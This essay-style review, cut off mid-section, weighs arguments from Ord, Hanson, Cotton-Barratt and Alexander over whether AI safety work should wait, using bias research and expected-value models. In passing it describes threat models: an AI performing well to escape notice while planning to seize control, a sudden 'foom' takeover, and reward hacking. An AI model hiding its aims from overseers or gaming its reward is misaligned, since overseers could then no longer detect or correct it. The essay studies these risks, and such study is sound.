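# The deferral argument in AI safety: the claim that it is too early to act, and how it has fared

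## What the deferral argument says and how to judge its record

The deferral argument is that work on a future problem with artificial intelligence should wait, because it cannot yet be done well or is not yet needed. In a typical version, *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that machines with general intelligence are a remote prospect, that there is "still plenty of time" to make them safe, and that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

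People have argued this way about AI for at least twenty years, and a few terms recur. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which is harder than it sounds. Brookings gives the example of a program that developers trained to collect points in a computer race. It learned to circle the course collecting points without ever finishing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

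### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capability that would cause the problem is distant.
2. Work done now would be poorly aimed, because nobody knows what form the problem will take.
3. There will be time to do the work later, when the problem is closer and clearer.
4. The effort has better uses today.

Therefore the work should wait.

Few people state all four. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* relies on poor aim and better uses. It argues that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes planning around them impractical, and that debate should turn to harms that already exist. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. He relied on distance and on having no idea "how to productively work on that", as quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*.

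The third premise depends on lead time, the time it takes to build a safeguard, a law or a research field. With thirty years left, there is time to put off a job that takes five years but not one that takes forty. The premise also depends on whether progress is gradual or sudden. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, expects abilities to rise gradually across many competing suppliers, with people handling most problems as they appear. If progress came instead in a few large jumps, a property Hanson calls lumpiness, people might have very little time to handle problems as they appear. Hanson's version of the fourth premise is unusual because it doesn't need a rival cause. He argues that money invested now will buy more analysis later, when there is more to analyse.

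Some people who take the danger very seriously support the second premise. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord described someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then discovers that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He called this loss nearsightedness. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he wanted other work to start at once, such as recruiting people, raising money and working out which direction to take, and he allowed that some early research might be needed to support it. Brookings also wants research on the misalignment of today's models to continue. Hardly anyone proposes doing nothing, and the dispute is usually about how much to do now and of what kind.

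### What people propose to defer

The premises change in meaning, and in strength, with the thing deferred.

For technical safety research, the distant capability is usually AGI, or a system able to escape human control. Poorly aimed research is a serious worry here, since a method that fits one design may be useless for the next. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared the demand for safe human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In a later version in TIME, he stressed the decades of careful engineering behind today's airliners, and the magazine's editor added a note about the trial and error involved. That trial and error matters because the analogy works only if people can survive the early failures and learn from them. Premature research,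 however, is a minor mistake, because it takes up some years of some researchers' time and nobody else has to use the results.

The deferral argument changes when it is applied to moral consideration for machines. The question, known as AI welfare, is whether an AI system has interests of its own. The relevant "capability" is usually the capacity to have experiences, for which there is no agreed test. The first premise therefore becomes a claim about what a given system is, rather than a forecast with a date. Brookings, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, makes such a claim when it holds that language models contain no mechanism capable of supporting experience. The third premise changes too. If the claim is wrong, the systems are already being harmed, and better policy later would not undo that harm. If people extend consideration too soon, they may take on duties to objects that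 feel nothing, at the expense of humans and animals who do.

A poorly aimed premature law does more harm than poorly aimed research, because it binds everybody, including those who thought it mistaken, and legislatures rarely hurry to repeal what they have passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. One proposed way out is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a named precaution if a model reaches a specified capability threshold.

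Someone can consistently fund safety research today and oppose a statute until there is better evidence, so deferral has to be judged separately in each of these areas.

### Deferral, denial and prioritising

Three other claims often travel with deferral, sometimes in the same sentence, and different evidence counts against each.

Denial is the claim that the danger will never come. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is a clear case. It groups AI with the population bomb and peak oil as catastrophes that never happened, and says without qualification that the people who warn about AI are not right. It does not argue for acting later. LeCun is harder to place. In a Facebook post he marked as not entirely serious, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and added that any risk of one was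 decades away. In 2023, as Taylor reported, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" while granting that machines would eventually outsmart people. This is denial with deferral as a fallback. If highly capable AI arrived early, that would weaken his claim that any risk is decades away, but not his denial that AI is a grave threat.

Prioritisers claim that another problem matters more. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to centre on accountability. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and treats talk of existential risk as a diversion from the concentration of economic and computing power. The fourth premise of the deferral argument sounds similar, but a pure prioritiser could keep their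 view even if AGI arrived tomorrow. A deferrer expects to address long-term risks eventually, and Brookings says explicitly that AI developers must do so before they build general intelligence.

The remaining claim is that action would do harm at any date. Some philosophers grant that AI threatens human existence but argue that safety measures make things worse. If AI systems are bound to fail sooner or later, they reason, safeguards may only postpone the failure until the systems are more powerful and the damage is greater. Waiting would not resolve this objection. Some complaints about regulation also apply at any date, for example that control over any restriction on research will fall into the wrong hands, or that the restriction will protect the largest firms. Someone who opposes action at any date may still say it is too early, because that sounds more polite.

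Asking what would change a speaker's mind helps distinguish the deferral argument from other objections. Someone who thinks it is too early to act should come to support action when the capability gets close, while someone who denies the danger, ranks it low or distrusts every remedy has no particular reason to change their mind at that point.

### The argument from the 2000s to 2026

In 2006 a paper commissioned by the British government raised the prospect of rights for robots. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark warned about superintelligent AI in 2014, the year Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Ord's essay appeared. In 2015 Ng made his remark, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) set out the case for earlier work. LeCun's Facebook post followed in February 2016. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause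 in March 2023, and hundreds of public figures signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that May. LeCun made his turbojet comparison in June 2023, a day before EU lawmakers approved draft rules on AI. Governments held AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill SB 1047 that September, and another summit followed in Paris in February 2025. The Brookings commentary appeared in July 2025, and the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026, ahead of that year's summit in India.

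### How to judge whether waiting was right

We can ask whether deferral was reasonable given what people knew at the time, whether it turned out well, and what anyone would have done instead. These questions can have quite different answers, but people looking back usually treat them as one.

One reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once one knows that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a short account of a little-known event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had occurred, and for most of these groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. In one group, students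 who read only the account gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, and those who had also read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons, the estimate for an outcome was higher among students who had read that it occurred, by about 11 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which details students thought mattered. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they could not fully set it aside.

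The experiment has a mixed record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful replication with 890 participants in 2021 and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. The wider finding has much more support. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count over 800 papers on the subject, with evidence from fields as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis.

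This mistake is easy to make about AI. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). A reader who knows they are no longer theoretical can easily feel that sensible people should have seen them coming in 2015. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. For the history of AI, that means going back to what people said at the time. In 2014, for instance, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Whether it was reasonable to wait in 2014 depends on evidence like that, and on how far people should have trusted it.

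Outcomes distort judgment in a second way, even when everybody knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician knew the same things in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect with 692 participants, including those who said outcomes should not count.

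Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can indicate what the decision-maker knew, and that the outcomes of a series of similar decisions teach people about the odds. Twenty years of saying "not yet" is arguably such a series. If forecasts keep overstating how far off advanced AI is, the next one deserves less trust, but that doesn't show that the first was unreasonable.

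Advice can also be sound even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a funder can pay for one piece of research, now or later. Let *p* be the chance that the capability arrives before the later date, which would make the late work worthless. Let *r* be the value of early, badly aimed work as a fraction of the value of well-aimed late work. Starting now yields *r* whatever happens, and waiting yields 1 − *p* on average, so waiting is the better choice whenever *p* is less than 1 − *r*.

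If early work keeps only a quarter of its value and the chance of early arrival is 30 per cent, waiting has the higher expected value, 0.7 to 0.25. Waiting was then the right bet even if the capability does arrive early. If early work instead keeps nine-tenths of its value and the chance of early arrival is 20 per cent, starting now is better, 0.9 to 0.8. A funder who waits has then made a mistake, even if the capability takes another thirty years and the forecast looks excellent. This calculation is crude, because it ignores the way early work can train people who do more work later and treats the stakes as equal whenever the capability arrives. But it shows why a wrong forecast of the date does little to settle whether waiting was a mistake.

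Judging deferral also requires asking what people would have done instead, which people tend to skip. A loss counts against deferral only if somebody could have taken a better course at the time, such as funding a research proposal that was turned down or passing a bill that was before a legislature, rather than an ideal law that nobody had drafted. If the effort that deferral freed went into fixing harms that were already occurring, deferral deserves credit for that. Small groups also worked on alignment throughout the period, so we need to estimate how much somewhat more work, or earlier law, would have added to what happened anyway.

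Deferral is vindicated if waiting was reasonable on the evidence available at the time and a feasible earlier start would have gained little. It is damaging if such a start would have prevented harm or saved time that later ran short. Deferral can be damaging even when it was reasonable. If careless deferral turns out well, that is luck and a poor reason to wait the next time.

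## The case for waiting until the problem is concrete

The most careful arguments for waiting come from Toby Ord, who regards AI as a possible threat to human survival, and Robin Hanson, who expects it to make up a large part of the world one day. Both think most research on controlling AI should come late, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime.

### Ord on the order of work

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risk depends on when someone does it. Nearsightedness favours waiting, because early researchers may choose the wrong risk or the wrong way of addressing it. Others might also have done the work anyway, or may later build tools that make it easy. Ord gave no calculation for his figure of less than a tenth, but a figure that low is easy to reach. If each of these four possibilities had an independent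 45 per cent chance of making the work worthless, about 9 per cent of its expected value would remain.

Ord set four effects against this, including course setting, self-improvement and growth. Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing its direction if necessary, which is more valuable the earlier it happens. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in ability that take little effort to maintain, such as through a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, through investment or recruitment. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

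The fourth effect, serial depth, is the only one that directly favours early research on the problem itself. Some work has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and extra people can't speed it up much. Ord was least certain about this effect. Examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how to weigh that against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

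Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mostly on general-purpose resources, which people can direct at whatever turns out to matter, and doing most of the specialist research in later decades. This advice depended on his estimate, based on expert forecasts at the time, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. As that time shortens, the problem becomes clearer and recruitment has less time to produce results. Someone who accepted the essay in 2014 and later came to expect AGI within ten years should have moved towards technical research, in keeping with the essay's principles.

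The argument is weakest where it separates building the field from doing the research. Ord himself allowed that a field might need early research to find out whether the risk was credible, to win over mainstream academics and to keep a movement going while its subject was still very abstract. Those are large exceptions. It is hard to recruit scientists to a problem that nobody has studied scientifically, so a plan to build the field first may require a fair amount of the research it was meant to postpone.

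### Learning control from working systems

Hanson goes further than Ord, because he would put off most of the field building too. He gave his fullest account in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He began with how people have learned to control other technologies. Car crashes are small, local and frequent, so engineers could wait for real crashes and study them. The designers of a nuclear plant have to anticipate accidents that may never happen, but they work from a particular plan and ask what follows if this pipe bursts or that strut breaks. Hanson argued that an abstract description of a future machine leaves very little to examine in this way.

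He also thinks society already has ways to restrain powerful entities. In 2017 he compared future AI systems to firms, cities and nations. These are stronger and in a sense smarter than any individual, but law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* gives the example of an AI that schedules a firm's taxis. If it stopped sending them where passengers wanted to go, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Hanson compares an AI that took over the whole firm to a manager who stages a coup against the owners. He thinks the usual defences against coups are adequate, and that liability insurance could cover bystanders' losses.

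These checks work when a failure is visible and leaves people able to respond. Insurance is no use against a catastrophe that also destroys the insurer. The failure may not be visible, either. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply by the podcaster Liron Shapira, Hanson pointed out that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. A commenter answered that an AI planning to seize control would have no reason to let revenue dip before it had succeeded. Watching revenue would catch poor performance, but it might miss an AI that performs well in order to keep its position.

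Hanson accepts that people must prevent some problems in advance. He told AI Impacts that the big question is what fraction of AI problems will be like that, and he expects it to be small. The history of cars and power plants can inform this judgement about AI but can't really settle it.

### Whether saved resources become safety research

Hanson's point that money invested now will buy more research later is stronger the longer the wait. At a real return of 3 per cent a year, a fund grows about nineteenfold in a century but by only about a third in ten years. Hanson expected human-level AI to take a century or more, which makes saving look very attractive. For someone who expects it in ten years, the financial gain is modest, and the case for waiting depends mostly on having better information later.

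Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that money is the wrong thing to count. A researcher who declines to work on alignment this year doesn't create an extra researcher later. A funder can save, but once the danger is obvious, those savings will be part of a large pool of money competing for a small number of qualified people. Hanson replied that there is no point debating priorities unless something can be moved from one use to another, whatever we call it. That's fair, but it doesn't show that this resource will grow if we delay using it. Trained people mostly come from earlier work in the same field, which is closer to Ord's idea of growth than to a savings account.

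Hanson holds that solving a problem mostly depends on the total resources devoted to it, so a large enough effort can start late and still succeed. Others in the same discussion doubted that fifty mediocre physicists could have replaced Einstein, or that fifty Einsteins would have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another commenter noted that more teams do help when each can try separately for the same breakthrough. Alignment probably contains problems of both sorts. The more it resembles general relativity, the less late funding can make up for lost years, and Ord's serial depth becomes more important than he supposed.

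### The engineer of the year 1000

When the interviewers suggested building a field of AI safety early, Hanson asked them to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He argued that people then could not have done anything useful, and that a field devoted to nuclear annihilation would have been absurd. He said a field is worth building only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it. If the need is ten times further away than that, it is much too soon to start.

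He still wanted some researchers on the problem, because someone always has to be competent enough to tell whether the time has come. He suggested that ten might be enough and a hundred probably would be. He thought the larger number would be easier to justify if the work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory. He also suggested that experts keep a list of the hard parts of intelligence and note which ones machines could handle, so that others would know when to begin.

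The analogy illustrates premature work very well, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question by placing us a thousand years from the problem. Hanson's rule about matching timescales gives a different result if AGI is twenty years away and a research field takes fifteen to mature. His interviewers raised a version of this point. They said that if AGI looks like today's neural networks with a few additions, research into how those networks work inside, or into training them against hostile inputs, could carry over. Hanson did not object to that strategy given that assumption, but he thought such methods were unlikely to produce broad human-level AI within twenty years. He also thought the subject already took up too much of the attention people give to the future.

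Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, made the same argument with the date moved to 1500, saying that nobody then could have worked out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. Shapira agreed that control is complicated in both cases, but saw no other similarity. People in 1500 did not expect to face, within a decade or two, machines far cleverer than themselves that might drive them extinct if the first attempt at control failed.

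### Why lumpiness decides the matter for Hanson

Hanson grants that his case would fail in one scenario, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated him on the subject in 2008, calls "foom". In this scenario, a small project finds a powerful improvement to its AI, the AI helps find more, and within hours or months it is stronger than the rest of the world put together. Hanson told AI Impacts that if this might happen in any year, people have to work ahead of time, because they can influence the event only before it happens and nobody can say when that will be.

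He illustrated the difference with a date two centuries off. Suppose first that human-level AI arrives in one jump, which is equally likely every year, and that the average wait is two hundred years. The chance of it next year is then 1 in 200, which Hanson agreed is high enough to call for some action. The chance is about 5 per cent over ten years and 22 per cent over fifty. The passage of time also gives no warning, because after a century without the jump the expected wait is still two hundred years.

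Suppose that progress consists of many small steps. Some will take longer than expected and others less, and these differences will largely cancel out. The total might be off by 10 per cent, which would put human-level AI between 180 and 220 years away. People could watch it approach and start safety work when it got near.

Lumpiness affects both quantities in the earlier calculation, the chance of early arrival (*p*) and the share of its value that early work keeps (*r*). If we wait ten years and progress is smooth over two centuries, *p* is practically zero and *r* might be Ord's one-tenth, so waiting is much better. If progress comes in a single jump, *p* is about 0.05. But if the problem gets no clearer before the jump, waiting doesn't help anyone choose better what to work on, so *r* is close to 1 and starting now is slightly better, by about 1 to 0.95. Early effort can therefore make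 sense under foom even when the yearly chance is tiny.

Hanson's evidence that progress is smooth comes from the history of innovation. The most heavily cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every academic field. The best available locomotives improved mostly in small steps. Big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work, which evens out the pace of progress. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but thought it was in line with seventy years of computing. He said he would change his mind if someone showed him single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or found that one design beat another by a factor of ten or a hundred after equal effort.

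The human species is an awkward case for Hanson. When his interviewers raised it, he answered that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in abilities such as watching and copying others carried our ancestors past a threshold where culture could accumulate. His account counts against a single brilliant redesign of the brain, but it also means that a few modest changes had enormous consequences, which is much of what people who fear a sudden jump worry about.

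A more general difficulty is that smooth progress may still be fast. Lumpiness concerns the size of the steps, but the time available to respond depends on how quickly they come and how many remain. Hanson acknowledged in his exchange with Dai that what matters is whether people get enough warning to move large resources to the problem. He was confident they would, because he was sure AGI was nowhere near. Dai had quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35 per cent within twenty. Hanson called those numbers "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them. His case for waiting therefore requires AGI to be far off as well as progress to be smooth. Christiano did not think foom especially likely either, but he disagreed with Hanson about how far off AGI was.

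### Urgency without a sudden jump

Hanson wrote in 2017 that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI this early, apart from wanting the present generation to control future ones. Dai drafted a list of other reasons in response and published it later. Property rights may not hold once AIs are far more capable than people, even if many AIs share the power. Building an AI that reliably has human values is likely to cost more than building one that doesn't, so if the unaligned kind comes first, the aligned kind may never catch up. AIs may take over the economy quickly by human standards, even if the pace is slow by theirs. Superintelligent AI may also follow soon after human-level AI and be able to change what people believe and value through propaganda or clever philosophy.

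Hanson told AI Impacts that an argument of Christiano's gave reasons to expect especially bad consequences, which is not the same as a reason to start long beforehand. By that test, Dai's point about property rights mostly describes how bad a failure would be. The points about catching up and the speed of the takeover are stronger, because they give reasons to think people would have less time to put things right, even if no single project outgrows the world.

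Dai's own main reason was that the safest approaches seemed to require answers to hard philosophical questions. Those answers might take a century even if people started at once, so a clear ten-year warning would come far too late. If that is right, there is reason to hurry even when the forecast is long. Hanson doubted that such answers would be much use, and expected the useful work to start once people could see the actual form of the systems. They disagreed about what kind of problem alignment is. Hanson's advice has much to recommend it if alignment is mainly engineering, but if some part of it is philosophy that doesn't depend on the machine's design, that part loses little from an early start, because nearsightedness hardly applies to it.

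### Using up credibility

Hanson also thinks early alarm does harm. He told his interviewers that enthusiasts have been announcing for fifty years that the time for space colonisation has come, and that the public has learned to ignore them. People have warned about robots for at least as long. If the warnings keep proving premature, the public may not listen when the danger is real. He contrasted this with computer security, where experts give cautious and roughly accurate warnings without a hundred thousand fans shouting alongside them.

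One of the interviewers, Robert Long, replied that most people in AI safety claim only a small chance of disaster. Hanson agreed that it is much safer to say that a pipe could break than that it will, but he doubted that a popular movement could control what its followers say. On this point his view does conflict with Ord's, since the recruitment that Ord favoured fills a subject with fans.

The worry about false alarms applies most to public campaigns and confidently dated predictions. A few dozen researchers publishing technical papers are unlikely to exhaust the public's patience, and Hanson said he was less concerned about their number than about the share of public-spirited attention the subject was taking. Staying silent is also risky, because a field that has never explained itself will have no credibility when it raises the alarm. How the public responds to false alarms is an empirical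 question, which Hanson addressed with an analogy rather than a study.

### Hanson's position since 2023

Large language models have not changed Hanson's view much. In *AI risk, again* he extrapolated from earlier changes in the rate of economic growth and predicted that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will enter a transition lasting roughly a decade, most likely caused by AI. Afterwards the economy might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. Hanson argued that a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems with alignment. For now he would save resources, or improve the control of existing organisations, for example through decision markets, in which people bet on the results of a proposed choice.

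The argument that the danger is too far off to worry about has thus gained a second support, the length of the transition itself. Shapira objected that we can't predict what a particular technology will do from a trend in economic eras, just as we couldn't predict the effect of a 100-megaton bomb on New York from growth statistics. Hanson answered that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating how fast the transition would go. Both complaints seem fair. But even if the estimate of a decade is right, it covers the time available to notice a problem, and solving a problem takes much longer than noticing it.

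When Shapira and Hanson debated in 2024, Shapira put the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 50 per cent and Hanson put it below 1 per cent. When GPT-3 was making news, Hanson had guessed that brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of human brains, were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. On that view, much of the research on language models is nearsighted. Hanson refused to shorten his forecasts, and *Updating my AI timelines* names him as one of the few exceptions to a general shift. But others share his assumption that AI will behave like earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

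Hanson doubted in 2008 that a small project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and so far none has. His other premise, that AGI is far off, has fared worse. In 2019 he said that experienced AI researchers were the best guide to how far there was to go, and that they uniformly said it was not close. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, had been further off. Eighteen months of results can't refute a forecast measured in centuries, but they do undermine the claim to know that AGI isn't close.

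Hanson told AI Impacts that it was a fine time to work on problems people already faced, such as hacking and deepfakes. Companies have since put AI agents to work on a wide range of tasks, and researchers can study how those agents fail. Even someone who still expects AGI to take a century could therefore follow Hanson's rule and support far more safety research than he wanted in 2019, as long as it dealt with existing systems.

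## The case for starting before the capability exists

Ord and Hanson both compared research done now with research done later. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, pointed out that nobody knows how much time will be left for later research. If AGI comes late, many people will have time to work on making it safe, but if it comes early, only those already at work can help. An hour spent today preparing for an early arrival might therefore do more good than one spent preparing for a late arrival, even if an early arrival is unlikely.

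### Cotton-Barratt's comparison

Cotton-Barratt split the possible futures into two groups. In the "soon" group, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AGI between 2015 and 2035. In the "later" group, this happens between 2035 and 2085. He left out dates after 2085 because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them.

Early and late arrival of the capability call for different work. To prepare for an early arrival, researchers would look for solutions directly, and might have to guess what kind of AI they would face so that they could solve at least some cases. For a late arrival, Ord's advice to recruit people and build up resources makes more sense, since those efforts can take decades to produce results.

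Cotton-Barratt then asked how the value of a little extra work on the soon problem (S) compares with the value of a little extra work on the later problem (L). His answer was

value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, and *n* is how relevant today's work will prove, allowing for the nearsightedness Ord describes. *r* is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. It appears inverted because an extra hour adds less when more total work is done.

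How much less depends on the assumptions. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt considered problems that take a certain amount of effort to solve, when nobody knows that amount even to the nearest power of ten. Suppose it could be anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to bring success. Going from 20 researcher-years to 40 then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution, and so does going from 2,000 to 4,000. One more researcher-year is therefore worth a hundred times as much when the total is 20 as when it is 2,000.

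This pattern, known as logarithmic returns, suits a research question unlike any that people have answered before, but not a job with a large and predictable part. If alignment needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine engineering, the first few hundred cannot finish it, however lucky the researchers are. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the assumption of logarithmic returns has a big effect on the result.

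### Two models and two answers

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. The median ratio of probabilities was 0.22, so an early arrival seemed about a fifth as likely as a late one. The median for relevance was 1.5 in favour of soon-work. The median for total resources was 10, meaning that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three gives about 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early problem was worth roughly three times as much as extra work on the later one.

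This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do. Ord's points about recruitment suggest otherwise, so Cotton-Barratt built a second model with the opposite assumption. In this one the total work on each problem grows exponentially, and adding 1 per cent to it today means that there will be 1 per cent more at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so the arrival date no longer matters. An extra hour counts for more where people have done little so far, because it is a bigger percentage of the total. The ratio becomes

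p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where *h* is all the work done up to now. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, work on the later problem is worth about half as much again as work on the soon problem.

In Cotton-Barratt's direct model, an hour of work only brings a solution slightly closer, and it helps most on a problem that will receive few other hours. In the growth model, it also attracts more work, and an hour spent on the later problem has decades to do so. This cancels the advantage that work on the earlier problem had from its shorter deadline, leaving only the smaller advantage of past neglect. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

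If soon and later are equally likely, the ratio of probabilities is 1 instead of 0.22. The direct model then gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both favour soon-work. The direct model favours soon-work if more than about 6 per cent of the total chance of AGI by 2085 falls before 2035, while the threshold for the growth model is 25 per cent. The median estimate in 2015 put that share at 18 per cent, so the direct model favoured soon-work and the growth model did not.

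Many forecasts have since moved past both marks. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world. That makes the two periods roughly equally likely, even though Ord is more cautious than many of his colleagues.

The numbers are unreliable. Cotton-Barratt had eight estimates of the ratio of probabilities, ranging from 0.17 to 1.7, and only five for each of the other quantities. Estimates of the ratio of total resources ranged from 1.4 to 30, and one person thought soon-work was only half as relevant as later-work. In the direct model, combining all the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of an extra hour fell with the square root of total work, the factor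 of 10 would shrink to about 3, and the two kinds of work would be worth about the same.

Cotton-Barratt therefore concluded that neither kind of work was likely to be hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in either was worth taking. He thought the field was probably doing too little to prepare for AGI arriving early, partly for a social reason. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AGI comes soon, then in most of the other 99 cases people will look back and feel that the chance was really zero, and that anyone who spent twenty years preparing wasted that time. Few researchers want to take that risk with their careers. He shared some of Hanson's worry about false alarms, since a field that seemed sure AGI would arrive early might look silly if AGI didn't come, but he thought researchers could guard against this.

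### Alexander and the locked punch cards

Cotton-Barratt's formula assumes that early work is at least somewhat relevant. If *n* is close to zero for any work done before the machines exist, it hardly matters how neglected the problem is. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander addressed that objection in a 2015 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

In his argument for taking AI risk seriously, Alexander claimed that people will eventually build human-level AI, that they will then build AI far above that level, and that human survival will in the end depend on whether its goals fit with ours. He was more than 95 per cent sure of each claim, but only about 50 per cent sure that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore begin. His readers mostly accepted the claims about the distant future but doubted that there was any point in worrying yet. They said that if Alan Turing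 had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, away from German spies. They thought research on AI risk in 2015 might one day look just as foolish.

Alexander answered that the aim was to identify the broad kinds of problem to expect, which doesn't require a design, and that nobody was trying to write the code for a future machine's conscience. He gave three examples. A system that learns by pursuing a reward may find a way to set the reward to its maximum and neglect the task, much as people with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button to stimulate them thousands of times an hour. A system that chooses by multiplying probabilities and payoffs may do whatever a stranger asks if the stranger promises or threatens something large enough. And a system may follow an order literally, in a way that nobody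 intended.

These problems affect whole classes of mind, and Alexander thought it would be extraordinary if future AI used neither learning from reward nor formal decision-making. The problems are also far from obvious, yet people had thought of them without an advanced AI to study. He compared such work to the theory of relativity. We know from relativity what prevents faster-than-light travel, even though we can't build a ship that goes half as fast as light. If the fate of the Earth ever depended on building a faster ship within twenty years, it would help not to spend ten of those years on basic physics.

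The Turing example supports Alexander better than his readers may have realised. In 1936 Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Similar reasoning shows that no scanner can catch every malicious program without sometimes flagging a harmless one. So by 1945 Turing had a result that still applies to computer security, and he got it by studying computation in general. But the result only establishes a limit, and engineers learned most of what they know about keeping intruders out by watching real intruders attack real machines. Early theory can show that a problem exists, or that one kind of solution is impossible, long before anyone can supply the protection, and its value depends on how much later work it saves.

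### Why Alexander would not leave it to successors

Even if research is possible now, people in the future will know more about the machines and might do it better. Alexander had two main reasons for not relying on them, and in both he argued that waiting would not bring the right kind of knowledge.

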